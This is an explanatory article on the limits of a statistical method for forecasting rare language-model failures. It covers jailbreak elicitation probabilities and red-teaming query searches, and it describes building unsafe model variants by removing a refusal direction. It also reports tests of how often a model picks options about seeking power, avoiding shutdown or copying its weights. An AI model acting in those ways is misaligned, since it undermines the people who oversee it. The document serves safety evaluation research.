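# Limits and criticisms of the method of Jones, Fithian and colleagues for forecasting rare language model behaviors

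## How the forecast is made and what it assumes

The Gumbel-tail method is a statistical technique for forecasting rare failures of large language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it on a set of queries, which are inputs such as user prompts. The method uses the test results to estimate how the model will behave over a far larger number of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues introduced it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* in February 2025.

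The method addresses a problem of scale. A test set typically holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures in a billion queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a more extreme example, in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A developer who tests a million prompts will most likely miss the problem, but users would send about a hundred such prompts in every ten billion.

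Jones and colleagues wanted to estimate the risks of rare behaviors before they appear, so that developers can act in time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths, finding a pattern, and using it to predict how cold the water is further down. Anthropic also acknowledges that the method "isn't perfect". When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value (a log error of at most 1).

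The paper has ten authors, eight of whom worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models: Erik Jones and Meg Tong, who contributed equally, Jesse Mu, Jan Leike, Roger Grosse, Jared Kaplan, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma. Mohammed Mahfoud was at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. William Fithian is a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. At JSM (2025), the yearly Joint Statistical Meetings, he spoke on estimating false discovery rates, the share of a study's apparent findings that are likely to be spurious. He also helps organize Berkeley AI Risk, a discussion community of faculty and students. Fithian appears to have made no separate public statement about the limits of the forecasting method. He and his coauthors concede some limits in the joint paper.

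### From pass or fail to a probability

An ordinary test samples one output per query and counts the failures. If every output is harmless the count is zero, and a zero gives a forecaster nothing to extend. Jones and colleagues therefore measure how close each query came to causing a failure. They first fix a target behavior, the unwanted output or action whose frequency they want to forecast, such as usable instructions for making chlorine gas. The elicitation probability of a query x is then the probability that one output sampled for x shows the target behavior:

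p(x) = Pr[B(o) = 1]

Here o is an output that the model generates for x, and B(o) equals 1 if o shows the target behavior and 0 if it does not. Language model outputs are partly random, so running the same query 1,000 times can produce 999 refusals and one set of instructions, which would suggest an elicitation probability of about 0.001. Two jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) may both fail when a tester tries them once, even if one has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the other 0.00001. A pass-or-fail test would then record the same result for both, although the first is a hundred times more likely to succeed on each try.

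The evaluation set is the m queries that the developer tests before release, and the deployment set is the n queries that the model receives after release. Nobody can check a forecast against billions of real queries, so Jones, Fithian and colleagues use a larger held-out set as the deployment set in their experiments. This set is at most about a thousand times the size of the evaluation set.

Much of the risk in a deployment comes from the tail, the small share of queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The central quantity in the method is accordingly a threshold, Q(n), which only one query in n reaches:

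Pr[p(x) ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n

Q(100) is the 99th percentile of the elicitation probabilities, and Q(10,000) is the 99.99th. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries gives rough estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but it is too small to estimate Q(100,000) directly. A forecaster can use an estimate of Q(n) for large n to calculate three measures of deployment risk.

**Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries:

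max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The true maximum over n queries represents the most effective jailbreak that the model will meet, and Jones, Fithian and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast it. Q(n) is close to this maximum, but it is a fixed number, while the maximum depends on which queries arrive. For large n, the maximum exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time.

**Behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ:

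Pr[p(x) > τ]

With τ at 0.5, for example, a query counts only if it produces the target behavior more than half the time. To forecast the share of queries that count, Jones, Fithian and colleagues find the number n′ at which Q(n′) equals τ. This share, called the behavior frequency, is then 1/n′.

**Aggregate risk** is the probability that at least one of the n queries, answered once each, produces the target behavior:

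1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across n queries, can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of only 0.0003, the aggregate risk is about 95%. Jones, Fithian and colleagues forecast this risk by simulating n randomly drawn elicitation probabilities, taking the most extreme 1/m of the distribution from the forecast and the rest from the evaluation set.

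### Fitting the line and extending it

Raw elicitation probabilities are awkward to extend, since they crowd together near zero and can never pass 1. Jones and colleagues convert each one into an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A probability of 0.00001 becomes a score of −2.44, 0.001 becomes −1.93 and 0.5 becomes 0.37. Higher probabilities have higher scores, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The forecast then takes four steps.

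1. The forecaster measures the elicitation probability of all m evaluation queries and converts each to a score.
2. The forecaster keeps the ten highest scores and estimates for each one the survival probability S, meaning the share of all queries that score higher still. Jones and colleagues do not state their exact estimate, but Schwarzer and Niekum infer from the published graph that it is i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest score.
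3. Ordinary least squares regression of log S on the score gives the line log S = a·ψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. The forecaster follows the line to the point where S equals 1/n and reads off the score.

Since log(1/n) is −log n, the last step means solving −log n = a·ψ + b, which gives the forecast score:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The joint paper mistakenly prints this formula with a minus sign in front of b. The line of algebra just above it shows the error, and Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct sign. Converting back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the forecast score into a forecast of Q(n).

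Jones and colleagues call a straight line in these units a power law. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. How quickly risk grows with scale therefore depends on the slope, which comes from the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. In a set of m queries, those scores run from about the ten-in-m level to the one-in-m level, a single power of ten regardless of m. A forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 extends the line by two powers of ten, twice the range used to fit it.

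Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler forecast, the log-normal baseline. It fits a normal curve to all m elicitation scores, using only their mean and standard deviation, and calculates the highest score to expect among n draws from that curve. (If the scores follow a normal curve, −log p follows a log-normal one, hence the name.) The baseline uses far more of the data, but most of that data describes ordinary queries. The Gumbel-tail method, which uses only the most dangerous queries, forecast better in most of their tests.

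### Why a straight line

The justification for the forecast comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate, from a few decades of river levels, the height of a flood that comes once in several centuries. Its best-known theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as the number of draws grows, the shape must belong to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers quantities with very heavy tails, and the Weibull family covers certain quantities with an upper limit. The Gumbel family covers many of the cases in between, including the normal distribution.

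A Gumbel distribution has a nearly straight tail on a logarithmic scale. The probability that a Gumbel variable exceeds x is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β) and the constants μ and β set the location and spread. For large x, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so the logarithm of this probability is close to −(x − μ)/β, a line with slope −1/β. Each time the score threshold rises by a fixed amount, the number of queries above it therefore falls by nearly the same proportion.

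This describes the maximum of a batch of queries, but the method fits its line to the scores of single queries. At high scores, the chance that the best of N queries exceeds a given level is roughly N times the chance that a single query does. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by N moves the line up without changing its slope.

None of this shows that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues support that assumption with an analogy to the scaling laws for training language models, which Kaplan and others described in 2020. As developers add computing power or training text, a model's average error falls along a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes. This error is itself the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct text. Jones and colleagues reason that drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous is also a kind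 of optimization, so −log(−log p) for the worst of n queries might rise in a straight line with log n. They present this as intuition and call it "one possible relationship".

The analogy is loose because training adjusts a model step by step toward lower error, while sampling more queries is a blind search, and no theorem connects the two. Even membership in the Gumbel family would not guarantee a straight line, because the normal distribution belongs to that family and its tail keeps curving on this scale. The case for the straight line is therefore empirical.

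### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and only two points, whereas the real method fits a line through ten. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the highest elicitation probability is 0.001 and the tenth highest is 0.00001. Then about one query in 1,000 is at least as likely to elicit the behavior as the top one, and about one in 100 is at least as likely to do so as the tenth.

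Between those two points, the rarity grows tenfold and −log p falls from 11.5 to 6.9, so it is multiplied by 0.6. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −log p by 0.6 again.

| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability | Elicitation score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.00001 | −2.44 | test |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | −1.93 | test |
| 10,000 | 4.14 | 0.016 | −1.42 | forecast |
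| 100,000 | 2.49 | 0.08 | −0.91 | forecast |

The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the target behavior about 8% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than once in a thousand tries. The regression formula gives the same answer, with a = −4.51 and b = −15.6. With the misprinted sign, it would give a probability above 99%, so the misprint is very unlikely to have affected the paper's own calculations.

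The same line also gives a behavior frequency. An elicitation probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.37, which the line reaches at about one query in 32 million. That is more than 10,000 times beyond the range of the test, and the formula gives an answer however far the line is extended.

### What has to hold

For such an answer to be worth anything, three assumptions have to hold.

- **Someone can measure the elicitation probabilities.** The ten highest scores determine the whole forecast, so errors in them pass straight into the line. A tester who relies on repeated sampling needs about 100,000 outputs from a single query to see a one-in-100,000 behavior even once.
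- **The tail stays straight.** The line has to hold from the range of the evaluation set all the way to one query in n. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it does not for normal, log-normal, Pareto (very heavy) or bounded tails. It can also fail when deployment contains a dangerous kind of query too rare to have turned up in the evaluation set.
- **Evaluation and deployment queries come from one distribution.** Jones and colleagues write this into their definitions and treat both sets as independent draws from the same source. A difference between the kinds of queries tested and the kinds met in use is a distribution shift. Their experiments changed only the number of queries, and they leave the effect of such shifts to later work.

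## Measuring each query's risk, and how accurate the forecasts were

Elicitation probabilities are hard to measure for misuse because harmful instructions can take many forms and someone has to judge every output. Jones and colleagues therefore used three substitute measures.

### Three stand-ins for a harmful answer

For each of ten chemical and nine biological substances, Jones and colleagues wrote one short sentence containing harmful information and picked a keyword from it, such as a necessary ingredient. To use a harmless example, if the secret were a cake recipe, the sentence could be "The cake is made with cardamom and honey" and the keyword "cardamom".

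The fixed-sentence probability is the chance that the model answers with one specific sentence, word for word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the exact value in one pass, without sampling. The calculation takes little compute and can measure probabilities far too small to detect by sampling. However, it ignores every other wording, including an answer that puts honey before cardamom or a full page of correct instructions. The share of harmful answers it misses may also vary between queries, so the ten highest-scoring queries may not be the ten most dangerous.

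The keyword probability is the chance that "cardamom" comes next, given the query and the words "The cake is made with". It takes just as little compute and gives higher values. But it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer, which is known as prefilling. Models usually refuse in their opening words, which this measure skips.

The keyword share is the proportion of sampled outputs that contain "cardamom". Jones and colleagues consider it closest to what they want to measure, but it requires many outputs per query. It can also count a useless recipe that mentions cardamom, or miss a correct recipe that uses another name for the spice.

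Most of the published accuracy figures are based on the two measures that take little compute. Those measures are reasonable for testing whether extreme values follow a straight line, because that test doesn't depend on what the values represent. But they measure the probability of a chosen sentence or word, so most of the misuse results show how well the method forecasts that probability.

### How close the misuse forecasts came

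Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries per substance with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to be helpful without refusing. They ran the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They then divided the queries into evaluation and deployment sets and checked each forecast of the worst query's risk.

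The often-quoted figure that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value applies to only one setting, forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Across all the worst-query tests, 72% were that close. The mean log error was 1.7, which means being wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal baseline.

Some of the forecasts behind these averages were very far off. If the 72% and the mean error cover the same forecasts, the successful 72% contribute at most 0.72 to the mean, since each has a log error of at most 1. The other 28% must then be wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500.

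Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the evaluation set. Averaging the published errors over deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries gives the following:

| Evaluation queries | Gumbel-tail log error | As a factor | Log-normal log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 105 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 43 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 22 | 2.3 |

With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the baseline was slightly better (2.10 against 2.15). The headline setting also extrapolates a hundredfold, but from nine times as many evaluation queries. The nearest setting in the detailed results, with 1,000 evaluation queries and 90,000 deployment queries, has a log error of 1.2, the second lowest of 36 combinations. That error is based on few forecasts, because a pool of 100,000 queries has room for only one deployment set of 90,000. Each pairing of substance and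 model therefore yields one forecast per stand-in.

The large log errors often matter little in practice, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny. For example, a forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a trillion has a log error of 3. Jones and colleagues also report absolute errors, the difference between forecast and truth, which averaged less than 0.02. But when the true probabilities are so small, always forecasting zero would also give a small absolute error.

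To forecast behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues used the keyword probability, because the fixed sentence rarely becomes likely enough to cross a threshold. They set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and forecast only where the true frequency was below one in m, too rare to expect in the evaluation set. Their forecasts had a mean log error of 0.80, or a factor of about six, compared with 3.66 for the baseline.

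That is a large improvement on the baseline, but the test limited how large the errors could be. The smallest non-zero frequency that can be measured in a pool of 100,000 queries is 0.00001. With 1,000 evaluation queries, every non-zero true value therefore lay between 0.00001 and 0.001, and a constant forecast of 0.0001 would have been within a factor of ten of all of them. Averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved the error, but a developer with only one evaluation set cannot do that.

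Using the fixed sentence and 1,000 evaluation queries, the method forecast aggregate risk with a log error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. These tests simulated up to 500,000 deployment queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000.

Outsiders cannot easily check the misuse figures. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the experiment is closed-source and that replicating it would mean releasing material with potentially dangerous uses. They instead tested the method on a model guarding a one-token password, where the exact probability of the harmful output is easy to compute without a stand-in.

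### Misaligned answers and red-teaming

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions in two-option questions. They wrote 107 questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights or important information elsewhere. They combined these with about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. In this test, the elicitation probability is the probability that the model picks the misaligned option.

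Across all questions, the mean absolute error for worst-query risk was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. This average includes questions on which some system prompt in the evaluation set had already pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5. The developer already knows about the problem in those cases, and the maximum probability has little room left to rise. On the other questions, where a developer needs a forecast, the error was 0.14 against 0.18, so the baseline's error was 1.3 times as large, compared with 2.4 times across all questions.

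When Jones and colleagues combined answers across random groups of ten questions, the Gumbel-tail method and the baseline were about equally accurate. The Gumbel-tail method had an absolute error of 0.07 and a log error of 0.10, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions are synthetic and that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior on open-ended prompts.

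Their last experiment concerns red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. A red-teamer with a fixed budget can generate many queries with a cheap model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) or fewer with a better one (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), which they assume is 10 to 100 times more expensive. They used their forecasts to predict which choice would produce the most dangerous query. The predictions were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often.

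Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. Jones and colleagues reasonably point out that a wrong choice matters little when the options are close. But a red-teamer can't know in advance which cases have such a large gap, and the paper gives no majority baseline for those cases.

Anthropic's summary for general readers includes the figures of 86%, 0.05 versus 0.12, and 79%, but omits those of 72%, 0.14 versus 0.18, and 63%.

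### Sampling whole answers

One misuse experiment did measure the keyword share. Jones and colleagues ran it on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries, sampling 100 outputs per query, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced any hits. They kept only cases in which no query in a first small test reached an elicitation probability of 0.5. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for at most 10,000.

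The mean log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. The mean absolute error is 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix, with no explanation for the difference. Jones and colleagues could not fit the log-normal baseline because too many queries had a measured probability of zero. They compared the forecast with an estimate that used the highest probability in the evaluation set, which had a log error of 0.47.

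The most important cases are those where the highest probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in the deployment set. The method correctly predicted 75% of them. Jones and colleagues do not report how often it wrongly predicted that the probability would rise above 0.5, and a method that always predicted this would have scored 100%.

The log error of 0.17 in the sampling experiment is not comparable to the 1.7 for the measures that need less computation. With 100 outputs per query, the smallest nonzero probability a tester can record is 0.01, so all nonzero estimates lay between 0.01 and 1, a span of two powers of ten (or 2.7 with 500 outputs). The fixed-sentence probability has no such minimum, so forecasts of it can miss by far more. The sampling experiment also used a different model and smaller deployment sets.

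Sampling noise is also a problem, because the method uses only the ten highest measured probabilities. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of 0.005, and a tester samples 100 outputs from each. Most queries will elicit the behavior at most once, but about 14 will elicit it three or more times by chance. The ten highest measured probabilities will then be 0.03 or more, at least six times the true value, and any slope among them will be due to chance. The comparison with the deployment set would not reveal this, because Jones and colleagues measured those queries with the same small samples.

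More sampling would reduce the noise, but the number of outputs grows quickly. Taking 100 outputs from each of 10,000 queries requires a million outputs. Jones and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the sampling needed. A tester could stop sampling early from queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, or use importance sampling, which samples likely harmful outputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Stopping early works only once some queries have produced harmful outputs. If even the most dangerous queries produce one only once in 100,000 tries, almost none will have done so in their first thousand outputs, and the tester can't tell which queries to drop.

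### Better estimates of elicitation probability

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adopt the importance-sampling idea. They criticize the earlier forecasts for relying on "hand-crafted proxies", meaning the probabilities of chosen completions. The criticism is fair for most of the results, but they overlook the sampling test on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

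An ordinary test can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. Jones, Fithian and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, 313 harmful requests containing no jailbreak. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model. They find a direction in its internal activations that is associated with refusing and partly remove it. They then sample from this unsafe version, have a second model judge each output, and give every harmful output x a weight:

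weight = (probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the unsafe version)

The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of samples, estimates the original model's elicitation probability. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 samples are harmful, and that each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The weights then sum to 0.1, and the estimate is 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would produce about one harmful output in every 10,000.

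Angell and colleagues report that this matches ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per query and excluded queries whose samples included no harmful output. The check therefore provides little evidence about accuracy for probabilities much below 0.0001.

They also name the judge's mistakes as a source of error, which can be serious when the behavior is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the arithmetic for content moderation. If 0.1% of items violate a policy and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flagged items are false alarms.

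Importance sampling can make this worse. In the example above, each harmful output has a weight of 1/5,000. A refusal has a weight above 1, because it is more likely under the original model than under the unsafe version. If the judge mislabels one refusal as harmful, the estimate rises from 0.0001 to more than 0.001.

An outside test found moderate errors. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. Its estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harmful request. The largest error was in the rarest category, where the true probability was about 0.0025. Their own method had errors of 14% to 26%. It samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort toward partial answers that seem likely to become harmful.

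An error of 129% is much smaller than the forecast errors reported in 2025, but it would still distort the forecast. In the two-point example from the previous section, the highest measured probability was 0.001. Overstating that value by 129% would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 8% to 18%.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also use an unsafe version of the model. They blend its next-token scores with the original model's in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than ordinary sampling.

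To get that figure, Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with which the model never complied in 100 attempts, and tested how well each method could separate those that succeeded at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. A method could rank the prompts perfectly and still get every probability wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the Gumbel-tail forecast needs the probabilities themselves. The straight line is also an empirical pattern that, as they acknowledge, may break in other settings. A developer who used these estimates in the Gumbel-tail method would be extrapolating from numbers that are themselves extrapolated.

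*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating how often random inputs make a small model produce a particular token, for events as rare as one in a billion. Some methods often returned exactly zero, which has no finite elicitation score and so can't be used to fit the forecast line. The best of the other methods depended on how heavily the comparison penalized underestimates.

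All of these estimators require access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs only prompts and responses. They used it to estimate how often artificially generated prompts cause overlong or repetitive output in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They have not applied it to harmful answers, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

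Better measurements should help the forecast, but Angell and colleagues tested this only over a short extrapolation. They took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, put a random 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries in the evaluation set, and predicted the worst-query risk in the other 70%, the deployment set. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and paraphrases of the same request could appear in both. They also worked directly from the measured probabilities without fitting a Gumbel tail, so the result doesn't show how accurate a straight-line extrapolation is over two or more powers of ten.

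## How extending the line can go wrong

The forecast could fail even if every query were measured perfectly, because it extends a line into a region that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues concede that the forecast depends on which queries happened to be in the evaluation set, because ten scores determine it. They also concede that the set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

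### The weight of the top score

In the two-point example, the highest of 1,000 elicitation probabilities was 0.001, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries was 8%. If the highest probability had been 0.0005 and nothing else had changed, the forecast would have been about 4%, and with 0.003 it would have been about 23%.

Using ten points reduces this effect only a little. If ten scores lie exactly on the example's line and only the highest one changes, the forecasts are about 5% and 19%. The highest score has the most influence on the slope because it lies furthest from the middle of the group.

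Changes of this size are common, even when the method's main assumption holds perfectly. If the true tail is exactly the line in the example, a developer who draws 1,000 queries will get a highest probability below 0.0005 about 21% of the time and above 0.003 about 37% of the time.

Fitting the line to more scores would reduce this noise, but the extra scores come from queries that are more ordinary. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. When the scores measured how unlikely a model was to produce the wording of a reply, fitting the line to 500 of them instead of 10 made the average error about six times as large.

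### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the forecast into three parts, plus a remainder that is small for some tails:

forecast score − highest deployment score ≈ noise + curvature − gap

A positive total means that the forecast is too high.

The noise arises because nobody knows exactly how rare the top queries are. The method treats the query with the highest of 1,000 scores as one in 1,001, but on average (on a logarithmic scale) that query is rarer, about one in 1,780. The difference is small for the tenth-highest score, which the method treats as one in 100 when the average is about one in 105. Because the method treats the riskiest queries as more common than they are, the predicted risk rises too quickly.

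Forecasts made from ten scores tend to be too high even when the tail is straight, and the bias grows as the line is extended further. When the deployment set has 100,000 queries, 100 times as many as the evaluation set, the average forecast is about as high as it should be for 460,000 queries. In the worked example, the average highest score among 100,000 queries corresponds to a probability of about 11%, but the average forecast corresponds to about 21%.

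The random noise is larger than this bias. For 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that the typical error from noise is equivalent to misjudging the number of queries by a factor of about 25, compared with 2.7 for the bias alone. They also show that no comparable rule based on the same ten scores could cut the mean squared noise by more than about half.

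Curvature makes the forecast too high if high scores thin out faster than the straight line implies, and too low if they thin out more slowly.

| Tail of the elicitation scores | What happens at high scores | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | They follow the line | None |
| Normal | They thin out faster than the line | Too high |
| Log-normal | They thin out more slowly | Too low |
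| Pareto | They thin out much more slowly | Too low |
| Bounded | They stop at a limit | Too high |

As the evaluation set grows, the curvature error shrinks relative to the noise for normal and log-normal tails, but not for Pareto and bounded tails. When Jones and colleagues plotted the tails they had measured by sampling whole answers, many but not all looked roughly straight.

The forecast can be far too low when deployment includes a dangerous kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose that one query in 10,000 is of a kind that elicits the target behavior 90% of the time, and that all other queries follow the line in the example. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. Deployment with 100,000 queries will include about ten, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000. The forecast from the common queries is still 8%, while the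 true worst-query risk is at least 90%.

This error always makes the forecast too low. Better statistics cannot remove it, because the scores of common queries may carry no information about the dangerous kind missing from the evaluation set. A developer would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of including even one dangerous query, and one is not enough to fit a good line. Its score would be far above the other nine of the ten highest scores and would tilt the line sharply upward. The ten highest scores reliably describe the dangerous kind only when the evaluation set contains many more than ten examples of it, which here would take several hundred thousand queries.

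Such kinds of prompt are plausible, since harmful prompts tend to cluster into types of attack. Even an unusual phrasing might be enough, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to attack the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

### Which way the forecasts missed

In the 2025 experiments, the method's forecasts were more often too high than too low. Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of their misuse forecasts and 24% of their forecasts for single misalignment questions. The log-normal baseline underestimated it in 72% of the misuse forecasts, and usually by more. In the red-teaming experiment, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast, a pattern that noise alone would produce.

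Overestimating a risk is usually safer than underestimating it, because an underestimate gives a developer a false sense of security. But a third of the misuse forecasts were underestimates.

Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real user prompts. They took 85,601 distinct English prompts labeled toxic in WildChat and computed the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive words. They tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and five of Google's Gemma 3, without any further training. For each model, they drew 44 evaluation queries at random, forecast the worst-query risk for deployment sets of various sizes, and repeated this 200 times per size.

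For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. The table shows the error at each model's worst deployment size (B stands for billion parameters, M for million).

| Qwen3 model | Too low by a factor of | Gemma 3 model | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
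| 32B | 19 | | |

Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. These errors are the worst across deployment sizes, so they overstate the typical error. The evaluation sets were also very small, whereas Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries. In a set of 44, the top ten scores used to fit the line are almost a quarter of the set, so the line describes fairly ordinary queries. An offensive first word is a poor guide to whether the whole reply is harmful.

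Schwarzer and Niekum also plot one failed forecast, for the smallest Qwen3 model with 250 evaluation queries and 2,050 deployment queries. The riskiest prompt had a 3.2% chance of an offensive first word, but the forecast was about 0.05%, which is 1.8 powers of ten too low. They say they chose this example to show a large error. It was the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts.

In a separate analysis of the same small model, the direction of the error changed as the evaluation set grew. They used a similar offensive-word score and deployment sets ten times the size of the evaluation sets. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation queries, close to correct with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. These errors were roughly equivalent to misjudging the number of queries by factors of 13, 1.4 and 29. With 5,000 evaluation queries, they also tried four other scores, such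 as reply length, and the average forecast was too high for three of them. They suspect that some of these scores have an upper limit, which the line overshoots, but their checks did not confirm this.

The source of the queries may explain part of the contrast with the 2025 results. Jones and colleagues generated the main misuse queries for each substance from a single instruction, which probably produced fewer kinds of query than real users do. In any case, a developer cannot treat the tendency to overestimate as a safety margin, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the tail and on the number of queries.

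### The distance to real deployment

The 2025 experiments extrapolated at most about a thousandfold, and even that figure overstates how much of the tail they covered. To estimate aggregate risk for deployments of more than 100,000 queries, Jones and colleagues resampled from the same 100,000, so no simulated deployment could contain a query riskier than the riskiest in that pool. A fresh set of 500,000 queries would contain a riskier one about five times in six. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that resampling slightly underestimates aggregate risk at these sizes.

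In their summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues describe calculating worst-case risks for millions of queries from tests of a few thousand. In the paper, they argue that a forecast for billions "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages means extrapolating across 6.4 powers of ten, compared with two for a forecast to 100,000.

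Their optimism has some support. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the mean log error for misuse did not grow between 10,000 deployment queries (1.29) and 90,000 (1.21). A developer who could test a million queries would also have to extrapolate over only 3.4 powers of ten.

Small differences in the line matter much more the further it is extended. In the two-point example, a highest probability of 0.001 implies that about one query in 32 million produces the target behavior more than half the time, or about 80 of 2.5 billion daily queries. With a highest probability of 0.0005, it is one in 590 million, or about 4 a day. With 0.003, it is one in 1.3 million, or about 2,000 a day.

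In a larger deployment, there are also more kinds of dangerous query that the original sample could have missed. A forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 can be wrong because of kinds with frequencies between roughly one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. A forecast to billions can also be wrong because of kinds with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, a range none of the experiments tested. "Slightly more" is therefore a fair description only if the tail stays straight and no new kind of query appears.

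### Training the model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model rather than the forecaster, since no forecaster can infer the risk of a kind of query it has no information about. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could make forecasts of its behavior more accurate by becoming more dangerous. In an early run without safeguards, the forecasts' squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore keeps only the training signals that would lower a query's risk.

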